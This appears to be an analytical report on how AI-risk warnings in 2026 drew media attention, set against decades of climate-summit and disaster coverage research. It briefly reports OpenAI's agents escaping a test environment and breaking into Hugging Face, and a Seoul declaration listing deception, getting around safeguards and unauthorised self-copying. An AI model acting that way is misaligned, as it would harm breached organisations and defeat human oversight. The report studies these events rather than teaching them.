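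Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post 83 minutes later. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior the employees were, the more worried they were. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had spoken out within 72 hours.

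IBTimes UK's *100 Million Views* (2026) reported the post's view count in its headline on the early afternoon of 10 September, London time. About seven hours later, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, put the count above 150 million. Both figures are round, and X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. If the average viewer saw the post three times, it reached about 50 million people.

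Far fewer people saw the rest of the thread. Coxon's most alarming post, which contained the sentence about the end of the decade, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo reproduced it. The reply from Hubinger, a manager who still worked at Anthropic, had 40.2 million.

The story also spread beyond the technology press. Coxon was on CNN the next evening, and that same day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. The celebrity news site TMZ ran *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) and, two days later, *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). The entertainment site Bored Panda ran *Stephen Hawking's 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*. The singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously, and a friend who reports on arts and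 culture asked Forlini, who covers AI, about the coming apocalypse.

Coxon's message lost detail as it spread. He told CNN that today's models did not scare him and that he feared AI being used to make itself more intelligent. The second TMZ headline reduced this to robots and a date.

| | Geneva week | Agent disclosures | Coxon's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–9 July | 16 July – 11 September | From 8 September |
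| Place on the scale | Scheduled | Sudden | Sudden, or an unannounced release |
| Main speakers | Panel chairs, diplomats | The companies, outside researchers, reporters | A departing employee and colleagues who stayed |
| Outlets | News agencies, the UN's own news service, Euronews | Reuters, newsletters, political magazines | Wall Street Journal, CNN, BBC, celebrity sites |
| Was danger the headline? | Sometimes, next to governance | Yes, at first as a cybersecurity story | Yes, as extinction |
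| Known reach | A record number of visitors to AI for Good | No figure | More than 150 million views of one post |

The last row compares unlike things. Nobody knows how many people opened the UN report, and viewing a post on X takes much less effort than visiting Geneva. The row on outlets is more reliable. It suggests that news of the panel spread mostly through institutions that routinely cover the UN, whereas Coxon's warning reached people who were not looking for news about AI.

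### How similar were the two warnings?

Bengio and Hubinger said almost the same thing. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Even Hubinger's number had been public for four years. Nolan points out that a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts produced a typical estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction, or something similarly severe, through loss of control over AI.

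Coxon's warning was easier to pass on than Bengio's because he gave a date, blamed two companies by name, and said "kill" where Bengio said "catastrophic harm". Wording can't fully explain the attention it got, since the 2023 extinction statement was just as plain and had the support of the heads of the leading AI companies, yet Forlini thought Coxon's might be the first AI warning to break into the mainstream.

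### Why did one of them travel?

The most popular explanation is the Hugging Face incident. Forlini and her editor, Jeremy Kahn, argued that it gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue, and Marks cited the break-ins in his thread. CARMA's press review fits this explanation, since loss of control returned as a theme of AI coverage between July and September. If the explanation is right, the UN panel got less attention because it came three weeks too early.

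But the incident alone cannot explain the attention. In July, the month of the first disclosures, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both were far more senior than Coxon, and the same incidents were in the news, but celebrity sites did not take up the letter. This was perhaps because a chief executive had signed it alongside the staff, which left no conflict to report.

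The second explanation is that Coxon gave something up, and people tend to believe a speaker who does. He left a company that had filed confidentially for a share offering in June, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. But other researchers had also resigned over safety, and few outside the field noticed. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* describes the safety resignation as a genre with its own conventions. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, was reminded of Blake Lemoine, who said in 2022 that Google's model LaMDA had become sentient. That story was also sizeable, but much smaller than Coxon's.

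The main novelty was the reaction of Coxon's colleagues. Each earlier critic could look like a lone disgruntled person, and most had criticized OpenAI, while Anthropic had largely avoided such criticism. This time, people who still worked at Anthropic, including the person responsible for its alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. For readers who could not judge the science, that agreement was probably the strongest evidence available.

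A third explanation is public anxiety about jobs and the energy use of data centres. Garfinkle wrote that people "are far more afraid" than in 2022, which may well explain why a warning succeeded in 2026 and not earlier. Anxiety does little to explain the difference between July and September, though. People were worried about jobs and electricity bills in both months, and the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI does more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed since March.

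Coxon was also easier to write about. ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) opens with Robert Oppenheimer, then covers Coxon's childhood, his gift for mathematics and the book on superintelligence he read at school. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". Editors know how to run a profile like that, but it is not a format that suits a panel with findings in seven domains.

Because there were only two warnings and they differed in at least five ways, nobody can calculate how much each difference contributed. The best guess is that the incidents made the subject credible and the colleagues' support made the speaker credible. The panel's next annual report will be a partial test, because it will come out after AI agents have broken into companies. It is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If coverage is again limited to news agencies and the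 UN's own service, that would suggest a concrete incident does little to draw attention to a scheduled report.

### What the sceptics say

Within days, Kat Tenbarge, a journalist who covers internet culture, raised two objections in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026). She cited reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months, and argued that the industry has long used predictions of doom to build market hype and influence regulation.

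Coxon had been at Anthropic for six weeks and had seen little of how its leaders make decisions, so his claim that the company is irresponsible needs other support. His short tenure matters less for his claim about what researchers believe, because he had worked in the field for three years and several researchers confirmed it.

This distinction was easy to miss in the coverage. Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon on the danger, but Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Anthropic defended its record in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, saying that it had always been open about the risks and pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. The public had only Coxon's word for his claims about the companies' conduct. Forlini complained that he offered no documents or specific examples, and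 no proposal that a regulator could act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting".

On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires alleged that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any third-party organisation. SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), on the forum Free Republic, copies the report in full. The report's sources are anonymous. One said the firm had booked Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for interviews to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

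If that is true, the resignation was less sudden than it looked. A publicist, some producers, a well-known campaigner and whoever prepared the first report at the Wall Street Journal knew the date in advance. That would place the resignation near the extinction statement on the scale from scheduled to sudden, as an unannounced release that surprised everyone else.

A publicist's work would not explain the size of the audience. A publicist can get a guest onto CNN, but is unlikely to produce 100 million views in a day and a half. The UN also had publicity staff, who put out a press release, a webcast of the launch and an executive summary in six languages, and arranged interviews with the chairs.

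The charge that people warn of AI's dangers to sell it fits executives better than it fits Coxon. A chief executive who says a product could end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, and investors may focus on the power. Coxon left, told other researchers to think about whether they should stay, and created a problem for his former employer two months before it sold shares. In the following days, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, and Amodei called for "pacing at the frontier". Delaying a share offering means giving up money, at least for now, though OpenAI's timetable had reportedly been slipping already.

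### How fast the story faded

No one has a daily count of articles about Coxon, so the half-life of the coverage can only be estimated roughly from what reporters were writing on particular dates. TMZ ran stories one and three days after the resignation. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, two more researchers left their companies for METR, which tests AI systems. On 15 September the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), ran a headline about a jump in public salience. Attention had certainly surged, but no poll had yet shown a rise in salience. Profiles of Coxon were still appearing on 19 September. By 24 September, the news was about his publicity.

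On 2 November, less than three weeks before Anthropic's public share offering, *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) asked the American financial regulator to stop it. The article objected on financial grounds, citing nearly $900 billion in spending commitments and unaudited results for 2026. Eight weeks after the 150 million views, a critic could oppose the offering for quite different reasons.

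The table shows how much of the September peak would be left on each date under three assumed half-lives.

| Half-life | 24 September (day 16) | 2 November (day 55) | 18 November (day 71) | 5 December (day 88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 14 days | 45% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 30 days | 69% | 28% | 19% | 13% |

Coverage of Coxon most plausibly had a half-life of one to two weeks. A half-life of 30 days seems too long, because more than a quarter of the peak would have remained in early November, and Coxon would have been hard to leave out of any article on Anthropic. A half-life much shorter than a week does not fit the profiles and revelations of late September. The Geneva coverage faded faster because it followed the programme, from the launch on 1 July to reports from AI for Good on 9 July, after which there was nothing new to report.

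These estimates are for Coxon as a news story. Attention to AI risk lasted longer because other events kept renewing it, including, by late November, new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. With any half-life in the table, most of the attention in November must have had a newer cause than the resignation.

### Using someone else's calendar

One of those causes was the share offering. American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell buyers what could go wrong, and Anthropic's prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". Nolan had pointed out in September that the companies would have to disclose such risks. The offering was an unusual kind of scheduled event for AI risk because the company had to include the warning.

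Campaigners also timed their criticism to the offering. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a 69-word text accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. The press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), presented the statement as a challenge "ahead of" the offering. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisation also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

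The same centre organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed and which almost anyone worried about extinction could agree with. The second statement was aimed at Amodei's company, and it mentions AI escaping human control but not human extinction. It brought together people who disagree about extinction but share a distrust of the company, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

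Reporters were already writing about Anthropic that week, so the campaigners did not have to persuade editors that AI was news. The National put the danger in its headline, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Two days after trading began, McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, included critics of the company's safety commitments in NPR's coverage. On 28 November Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, wrote about the company's split with the safety movement that had helped to create it. The subject stayed in the news for at least ten days, slightly longer than the Geneva week.

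The disadvantage was that the other story was so large. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering was the largest ever and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Nothing suggests that the statement's audience came close to Coxon's. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, compared with about 350 who signed in May 2023, but the website let anyone with an email address add a name.

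Investors seem not to have minded either warning. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed the first day 17 percent above the offer price. This is weak evidence that danger attracts investors, because the buyers may have ignored the warning. It also doesn't prove that the campaigners failed, since they were addressing the public and lawmakers as well as shareholders. The article's headline came from the prospectus, so the legal duty to disclose had put extinction in the news without the campaigners' help.

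A company goes public only once, so the tactic has a limited future. OpenAI's offering, now expected in 2027 at the earliest, would be the next such occasion. Listed companies in the United States must also describe their main risks in every annual report, so Anthropic can repeat its warning each year and faces a legal penalty if it misleads investors. However, companies tend to copy these passages from year to year, and a warning that reads the same as last year's is unlikely to make the news.

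## Climate change, where both kinds of event have decades of data

The comparison for 2026 rests on two warnings, but climate change offers many more cases. Governments have met at a UN climate conference (Conference of the Parties, or COP) almost every year since 1995, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published scientific assessments since 1990. Floods and heatwaves, by contrast, come without notice. With this many events, researchers can estimate the average effect of each kind. Conferences have mostly raised newspaper coverage more than disasters have, but it is much less certain whether conferences change public concern.

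### How researchers estimate the effect of an event

The outcome is usually the share of a newspaper's articles that mention climate change, because a plain count would also rise if the paper published more articles overall. In its simplest form, a model for monthly data is:

C(t) = a + ρ·C(t−1) + β·S(t) + γ·D(t) + e(t)

C(t) is the share in month t. S(t) is 1 in a month with a summit and 0 otherwise, and D(t) is the same for disasters. β and γ are the effects of summits and disasters on the share in the month they occur, and e(t) is the part the model doesn't explain.

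The term ρ·C(t−1) controls for earlier coverage. Without it, the estimated effect of a summit that happened to follow a flood would include coverage that the flood had started. The coefficient ρ also gives the half-life of an event's effect. If ρ is 0.5, an event that adds β in its own month adds half of that the next month, a quarter the month after, and 2β in total.

This model can't show that an event raised the baseline, because every effect eventually fades to zero when ρ is below 1. To test for a lasting rise, a researcher would have to add a variable that switches from 0 to 1 at the event and stays there.

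COPs suit this kind of analysis because governments fix the dates well in advance, so a burst of coverage cannot have caused the conference. Bletchley suits it less well because Rishi Sunak proposed the summit while concern about AI was already growing. Climate researchers often call COPs "focusing events", but COPs do not meet Birkland's definition because they are scheduled.

### Conferences against disasters

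For *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2012) collected 153,261 articles from 27 countries, covering 1996 to 2010. They modelled monthly coverage in two newspapers each from Australia, Germany and India. They measured conferences by the share of days in the month on which a COP was in session, and disasters by an index of deaths, people affected and financial damage. They also counted parliamentary business, research articles, and press releases from environmental groups and energy companies. They modelled the change in coverage from one month to the next, rather than using the previous month's coverage as a predictor, and let part of the change the model didn't explain in one month carry over to the next.

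The table gives their standardised coefficients. A value of 0.3 means that coverage rises by 0.3 standard deviations when the predictor rises by one.

| Predictor | Australia | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate conference | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Extreme weather at home | None detected | 0.31, and 0.22 the next month | None detected |
| IPCC assessment report | None detected | 0.18 the next month | None detected |
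| Press releases from international environmental groups | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21, and 0.23 the next month |
| Parliamentary activity at home | 0.26 the next month | 0.19 the next month | None detected |
| Variation explained by the whole model | 39% | 44% | 27% |

Only the conferences and the environmental groups had an effect in all three countries. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that weather plays a subordinate role, but the German results are less clear-cut. Extreme weather there had almost as much effect as a COP in the month it occurred, and unlike a COP it also had an effect the next month. The researchers trace this mostly to the flood on the river Elbe in August 2002. Extreme weather is more frequent in Australia and India, and no single event there stood out as much. An exceptional disaster could therefore have about as much effect as a conference, but ordinary ones had little.

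Standardised coefficients also tend to be larger for events that happen often. A predictor for an event that occurs once in 158 months hardly varies, so its coefficient will be small even if the event was large. If a one-off event and each annual conference raised coverage by the same amount, the conference's coefficient would be three to four times as large. The table is therefore better evidence of how much of the variation in coverage over fourteen years each kind of event explains than of how much attention a single event draws.

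A later study avoids this problem by estimating the effect per event. Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact on climate change media*, searched almost 8.7 million articles that nine German newspapers published between 1990 and 2021. About 90,000 contained a climate term, and the average weekly share was 1.56 percent. Their weekly model estimates a separate coefficient for each of the three weeks before an event, the week of the event and the five weeks after it, so it doesn't assume how fast attention fades. They compare each newspaper with itself and control for elections, foreign disasters and other news.

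| Event | Kind | Extra share of articles, total | Weeks with an effect | Climate articles per article about the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate conference | Scheduled | 2.6 points | 5 | 1.03 |
| IPCC report | Scheduled | 1.1 points | 2 | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall | Sudden | 0.88 points | 2 | 0.62 |
| New climate law | Mostly scheduled | 0.53 points | 4 | 1.73 |
| Climate protest | Mostly announced ahead | 0.49 points | 4 | 3.34 |
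| G7 or G8 summit | Scheduled | 0.27 points in its own week | 1 | 0.17 |
| Heatwave | Sudden | 0.23 points | 1 | 0.18 |

A COP added 0.80 points in its opening week, about half as much again as the average. The effect began a week before the conference and was gone about two weeks after it closed, lasting longer than that of any other event in the study. But a COP itself lasts about two weeks, so most of the effect is coverage during the conference. Each COP drew three times as much climate coverage as an extreme rainfall event and eleven times as much as a heatwave, though heatwaves are the deadliest weather events in Germany.

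Even so, a COP accounts for little of a year's climate coverage. If a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a week, these averages imply about 811 climate articles a year, of which the conference adds 26, or 3 percent. Extreme rainfall would add about nine. The calculation leaves out any long-run effect a conference has on coverage, which the model was not built to measure.

The average for disasters also includes events of very different severity. The researchers counted only the rainfall events and heatwaves that affected the most people, but a flood that destroys whole villages and a wet week over a large city could both qualify. COPs vary less, since each has the same parties, the same length and much the same agenda.

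The most extensive recent study, *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* (Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak, 2026), covers 22 European countries from 2014 to 2019 and uses 1.2 million articles from 2,481 online news outlets. COPs, G7 summits and climate activism increased climate coverage, while football tournaments and the Olympics reduced it. These effects were larger in national outlets than in regional ones. Unusually warm weeks also increased coverage, and by significantly more when they coincided with a COP.

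That last result is relevant to whether scheduled events and shocks work together. A COP gives reporters who are already writing about climate change a reason to treat warm weather as part of the story. But COPs took place in winter in this period, so the finding is weak evidence on whether a conference helps people connect a summer disaster to climate change.

### Coverage of the event and coverage of the problem

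A disaster can get heavy news coverage without drawing attention to its cause. To measure this, Lochner and colleagues divided each event's effect on climate coverage by its effect on stories about the event itself. The ratio for heatwaves was 0.18, or one added climate story for every five or six added stories about the heat. The ratio for COPs was almost exactly 1, because stories about the conference mention climate change but the conference prompts few other climate stories. For IPCC reports, the ratio was slightly higher, at about 1.3.

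Climate protests have the highest ratio, but both numbers in it are small. In its first week, a protest added 0.17 points of climate coverage and about 0.05 points of stories about the protest. Its total effect is less than a fifth of a COP's.

Heatwaves raised coverage of heat in all three decades of the study but raised coverage of climate change only in the last, from 2012 to 2021. The change coincided with a rapid increase in attribution studies, in which scientists estimate how much global warming contributed to a particular weather event. Lochner and colleagues suggest that these studies helped reporters connect heatwaves to climate change, though newspapers were also paying more attention to climate change generally.

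Regular summits of heads of government can raise or lower coverage of an issue, depending on whether the leaders discuss it. In the 1990s, climate coverage fell by 0.18 points in the week of a G7 or G8 summit, probably because other subjects took the space. By the last decade, these summits were raising it by 0.79 points.

### Did the baseline rise?

Coverage of climate change rose to a new level, but the annual conferences alone do not explain the timing. In the 27 countries that Schäfer and colleagues studied, climate change accounted for an average of 0.20 percent of articles in 1997–2000, 0.29 percent in 2001–2005 and 1.26 percent in 2006–2009. Most of the increase came within a few months, in late 2006 and early 2007, and coverage stayed at the higher level until the end of 2009. Governments had already held eleven annual conferences before the increase, and coverage had grown slowly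 over that period.

Around the time of the jump, Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the costs of climate change that October, and the IPCC released its fourth assessment in 2007. The film and the Stern Review were one-off events, the assessment was part of a series, and none was a natural disaster. The study cannot separate their contributions to the jump. Schäfer and colleagues tested whether the events in their model changed attention permanently, and found effects only in the same month or the next.

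The rise may have lasted because governments, companies and campaign groups had begun to treat climate change as part of their regular work. When Schäfer and colleagues wrote, most of the national climate laws in force dated from 2007 or later. This resembles Downs's account, in which institutions outlive the excitement that created them. The conferences may also have mattered indirectly, by keeping officials and campaigners in contact until the public was ready to listen.

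Attention to climate change still slumped, even though COPs took place every year. Coverage stopped growing around 2009. In Europe, according to Peisker and colleagues, public concern fell until 2012 after the global recession, stagnated in 2014 and 2015, and rose markedly from 2016.

Lochner and colleagues found that the effect of a COP in its opening week grew from 0.56 points in the 1990s to 1.4 points in 2012–2021. Climate coverage was also rising overall, so this growth doesn't prove that each conference built on the one before. In the German newspapers that Schäfer and colleagues studied, coverage grew more than sixfold between the late 1990s and the late 2000s. The effect of a COP may therefore have become larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to other climate coverage.

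Their model cannot show whether COPs raised the baseline level of coverage, because it gives every year its own average. If a November conference raised coverage throughout the following year, the rise would be included in that year's average and not in the estimated effect of the conference.

### From coverage to concern and to Congress

Americans grew less worried about climate change after 2007, even though the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 produced one of the highest peaks in media coverage on record. The share who worried about it a great deal fell from 41 percent in 2007 to 28 percent by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. To explain such swings, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern. The surveys had 84,086 respondents, according to Scientific American.

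They tested five influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, signals from political leaders, and campaigning for and against action. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and scientific information had a minimal one. The actions of politicians and advocacy groups had a much larger effect. Neither scheduled reports nor disasters changed public opinion much by themselves, at least in this period.

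Their index covers the whole country and could miss local effects, because a heatwave in Texas barely changes a national average. Peisker and colleagues reached a different result using regional data from twelve waves of the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, with 620,469 respondents in 200 regions. They counted respondents as concerned if they named climate change as one of the two most important issues facing the EU, which measures salience, not worry. Concern rose after unusually warm weeks. It also rose by about 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra climate coverage in national outlets, while coverage in regional outlets made no detectable difference.

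National coverage explained only about 15 percent of the effect of warm weather on concern. The rest did not pass through the measured volume of news, so people were presumably reacting to the heat itself. National coverage also had a stronger effect at high volumes and no detectable effect at low ones, which suggests that a brief, modest rise in coverage may not change opinion.

The study cannot show that COPs raise concern, because none of the surveys took place during or just after one. It is plausible that the conferences increase coverage and that coverage raises concern, but the study did not measure the whole chain. The claim that coverage causes concern also assumes that no third factor, such as a speech by a party leader, drives both within the same year.

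*Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005* (Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz, 2011) used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past and the past of the others. In this model, news coverage and Congress can influence each other, whereas the simple model above treats coverage as the only outcome. The study included carbon dioxide levels, a national index of weather extremes, high-profile international events and the output of climate science. These factors generally increased attention, but their effects differed between the press and Congress. Because the weather measure was a national index, the study doesn't compare a conference with any particular hurricane or flood.

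Coverage in the New York Times was very low before the 1980s and rose steeply in 1988. That June, during a severe heatwave and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. The hearing was a scheduled event, but much of its impact came from the weather.

Sudden weather shocks also appear to affect lawmakers. *Weather, Salience of Climate Change and Congressional Voting* reports that Americans search more for "climate change" and "global warming" during extreme temperatures or an unusual lack of snow. It also finds that, between 2004 and 2011, members of Congress were more likely to vote for environmental measures when their home state had unusual weather. Peisker and colleagues found no significant effect of unusual temperatures on searches in European regions, so the link between weather and searches may not hold everywhere.

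Some politicians raise a subject on their own schedule. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse gave a weekly speech on climate change, and *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, treats such advocacy by party leaders as critical to American climate politics. These speeches keep the subject in the Congressional Record even in weeks without a conference or a flood. But a simple count of speeches would confuse one senator's persistence with the whole chamber's attention.

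### How far the results apply to AI

The climate results suggest that a summit can draw more coverage than a typical shock, while the comparison of July and September 2026 suggests the opposite for AI. Climate differs from AI in at least four ways that make the climate figures a poor forecast for AI.

Governments negotiate binding texts at COPs. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, failed to agree on its successor at Copenhagen, and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Reporters could write about who would have to cut emissions and by how much. The AI summits have produced voluntary declarations, so they give reporters less of a contest to follow. Coverage also depends on which country hosts. During the 2007 conference in Bali, Indonesian coverage was 3.2 times as high as in the surrounding months, compared with an average of 1.4 times in other countries. Heavy British coverage of Bletchley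 would therefore be weak evidence of attention elsewhere.

The review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show that regular meetings under a treaty don't guarantee news coverage. The treaty came into force in 1970, and almost every country belongs to it. Its members have met to review it about every five years since 1975, usually for four weeks, but the meetings rarely become major news outside the specialist press. There seems to be no weekly count of their coverage like the German one. Their most important deadline came in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty and did so indefinitely. Since then the treaty has stayed in force even when a conference fails, as in 2015 and 2022, whereas an expiring law lapses unless it is renewed. Public fear doesn't depend on the conferences either. In April 2023, eight months after the 2022 conference failed, Americans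 ranked nuclear weapons joint first among possible causes of human extinction, probably because of the war in Ukraine.

Protest movements and campaign groups also gather around COPs. Schäfer and colleagues found that press releases from international environmental groups had nearly as much influence on coverage as the conferences. The two effects are hard to separate, since the groups concentrate their campaigns on conference weeks and may also issue more press releases when newspapers are already interested. AI has no movement of comparable size or age. The campaign against Anthropic's share offering used a similar tactic, but it was timed to a company's calendar rather than a summit.

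The third difference is when each series began. COPs became established when newspapers and broadcasters still decided much of what people saw. An AI summit now competes for attention with social media posts such as Coxon's. The German and European studies count only articles from news organisations, so they may underestimate shocks that spread first on social media.

The AI series is also young, so the climate figures from the 1990s are a fairer comparison than those from the 2010s. In the 1990s, COPs were the only events with a detectable positive effect on climate coverage. IPCC reports did not even increase stories about the IPCC. By that standard, the low profile of the International AI Safety Report would be normal, and it is no evidence that later editions will also get little attention. But newspapers took more than ten years to notice the climate reports, which is a long time for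 a technology that changes every few months.

Finally, the sudden events that climate researchers study are mostly weather, which harms people whether or not anyone mentions the climate. The AI shocks of 2026 were instead disclosures and a resignation. The nearest climate equivalent is "Climategate", the 2009 release of emails from climate scientists, which critics used to question the science. Lochner and colleagues include it only as a control, so their results do not show how a scandal compares with a conference.

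The weather results are a better guide to AI accidents. News outlets can cover a break-in by AI agents as a cybersecurity story, just as they can cover a heatwave as a health story. If the comparison holds, incidents will draw more attention to AI risk when investigators can quickly establish what the system did and why. The outside researchers' report on the Hugging Face incident served roughly the same purpose as an attribution study of a flood.

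A researcher could run the German model on AI coverage today, but four summits provide little data. If AI coverage varied as much from week to week as German climate coverage, and the researcher also had nine newspapers, the standard error of a summit's first-week effect would be roughly 0.33 points, about 2.5 times the error for 26 COPs. An effect as large as a COP's (0.80 points) would just be detectable, but one as large as an IPCC report's (0.61 points) would not. A finding that AI summits had no significant effect on coverage would therefore be weak evidence that they had none.

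## What summits, reports and shocks left behind in government

Climate conferences have produced treaties, which governments have to deal with even when newspapers lose interest. The AI summits have produced declarations, a scientific report and a group of institutes that test AI models. By early December 2026, the shocks of that summer and autumn had produced an agreement between the White House and six companies, a task force and several draft federal laws. The wording of these documents is better evidence of what governments were paying attention to than the number of ministers who attended.

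### How the first shocks led to a calendar

The timing of Rishi Sunak's proposal suggests that the shocks of 2022 and 2023 helped bring about the Bletchley summit. The countries that met there shared some of the concern behind the extinction statement, since their declaration warned of "unintended issues of control". This doesn't prove the link, and Britain might have hosted something similar anyway. The G7, the regular summit of seven large rich democracies, had launched talks on AI in Hiroshima about ten days before the statement. But those talks led to a code of conduct for developers, not a summit on AI safety.

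Participants confirmed the next summit hosts on the first day at Bletchley, according to a UK government (2023) press release. South Korea would hold a second summit within six months and France a third about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). Both were a little late, since Seoul came after six and a half months and Paris after fifteen. The OpenAI board crisis began two weeks after Bletchley, when the next hosts had already committed, and led to no meeting in the series.

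A smaller group at Bletchley also made an agreement on testing the most capable models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had joined the main declaration but was not in this group. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul.

### Four summits and what their participants signed

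The table roughly tests the common complaint that the series continued while risk slipped down its agenda. It counts how often the word "risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", appears in the full version of each agreed text.

| Summit | Who agreed to the text | Uses of "risk" | Severe harm in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | Catastrophic harm, from misuse or loss of control |
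| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | None |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | None |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, after late additions | 0 | None |

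The second summit, held in Seoul, dropped "safety" from its title but still covered the subject. The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is more specific about danger than anything agreed at Bletchley. It lists ways a system might escape oversight, including deception, getting around safeguards and copying itself without permission. Ministers also planned to work with companies to define the level at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Two years after the Seoul summit, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

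The governments' joint statement in Paris did not return to those thresholds. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) covers access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development, and uses the word "risks" only once, about the integrity of information. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but this reads as a courtesy. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, a report for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, described the discussion of risks as sidelined.

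The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. The British government complained that it did too little on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used a speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The refusals do not mean that either country wanted the statement to say more about risk, or less.

The declaration adopted in New Delhi contains neither "risk" nor "safety". *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a short section on "secure and trusted AI", does not mention the earlier summits, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Companies made some voluntary promises of their own, including on measuring how people use AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed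 at global summit*, 2026).

But almost everyone endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and Britain signed, having declined to in Paris, and so did 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, compared with 22 in Paris. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three further endorsements within days. A text that asks for little is easy to sign, but the Paris statement also asked for little about risk, and the United States still didn't sign it. The change of subject may therefore have had as much to do with the attending governments' politics as with the wish for more signatures.

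A word count measures only what diplomats could agree to print. Delegates in New Delhi may have discussed loss of control at length without the declaration mentioning it, and "security" can cover some of what others call safety. But the fall from 18 and 22 to 1 and 0 is too large to be explained by vocabulary alone. The complaint holds for Paris and New Delhi but not for Seoul.

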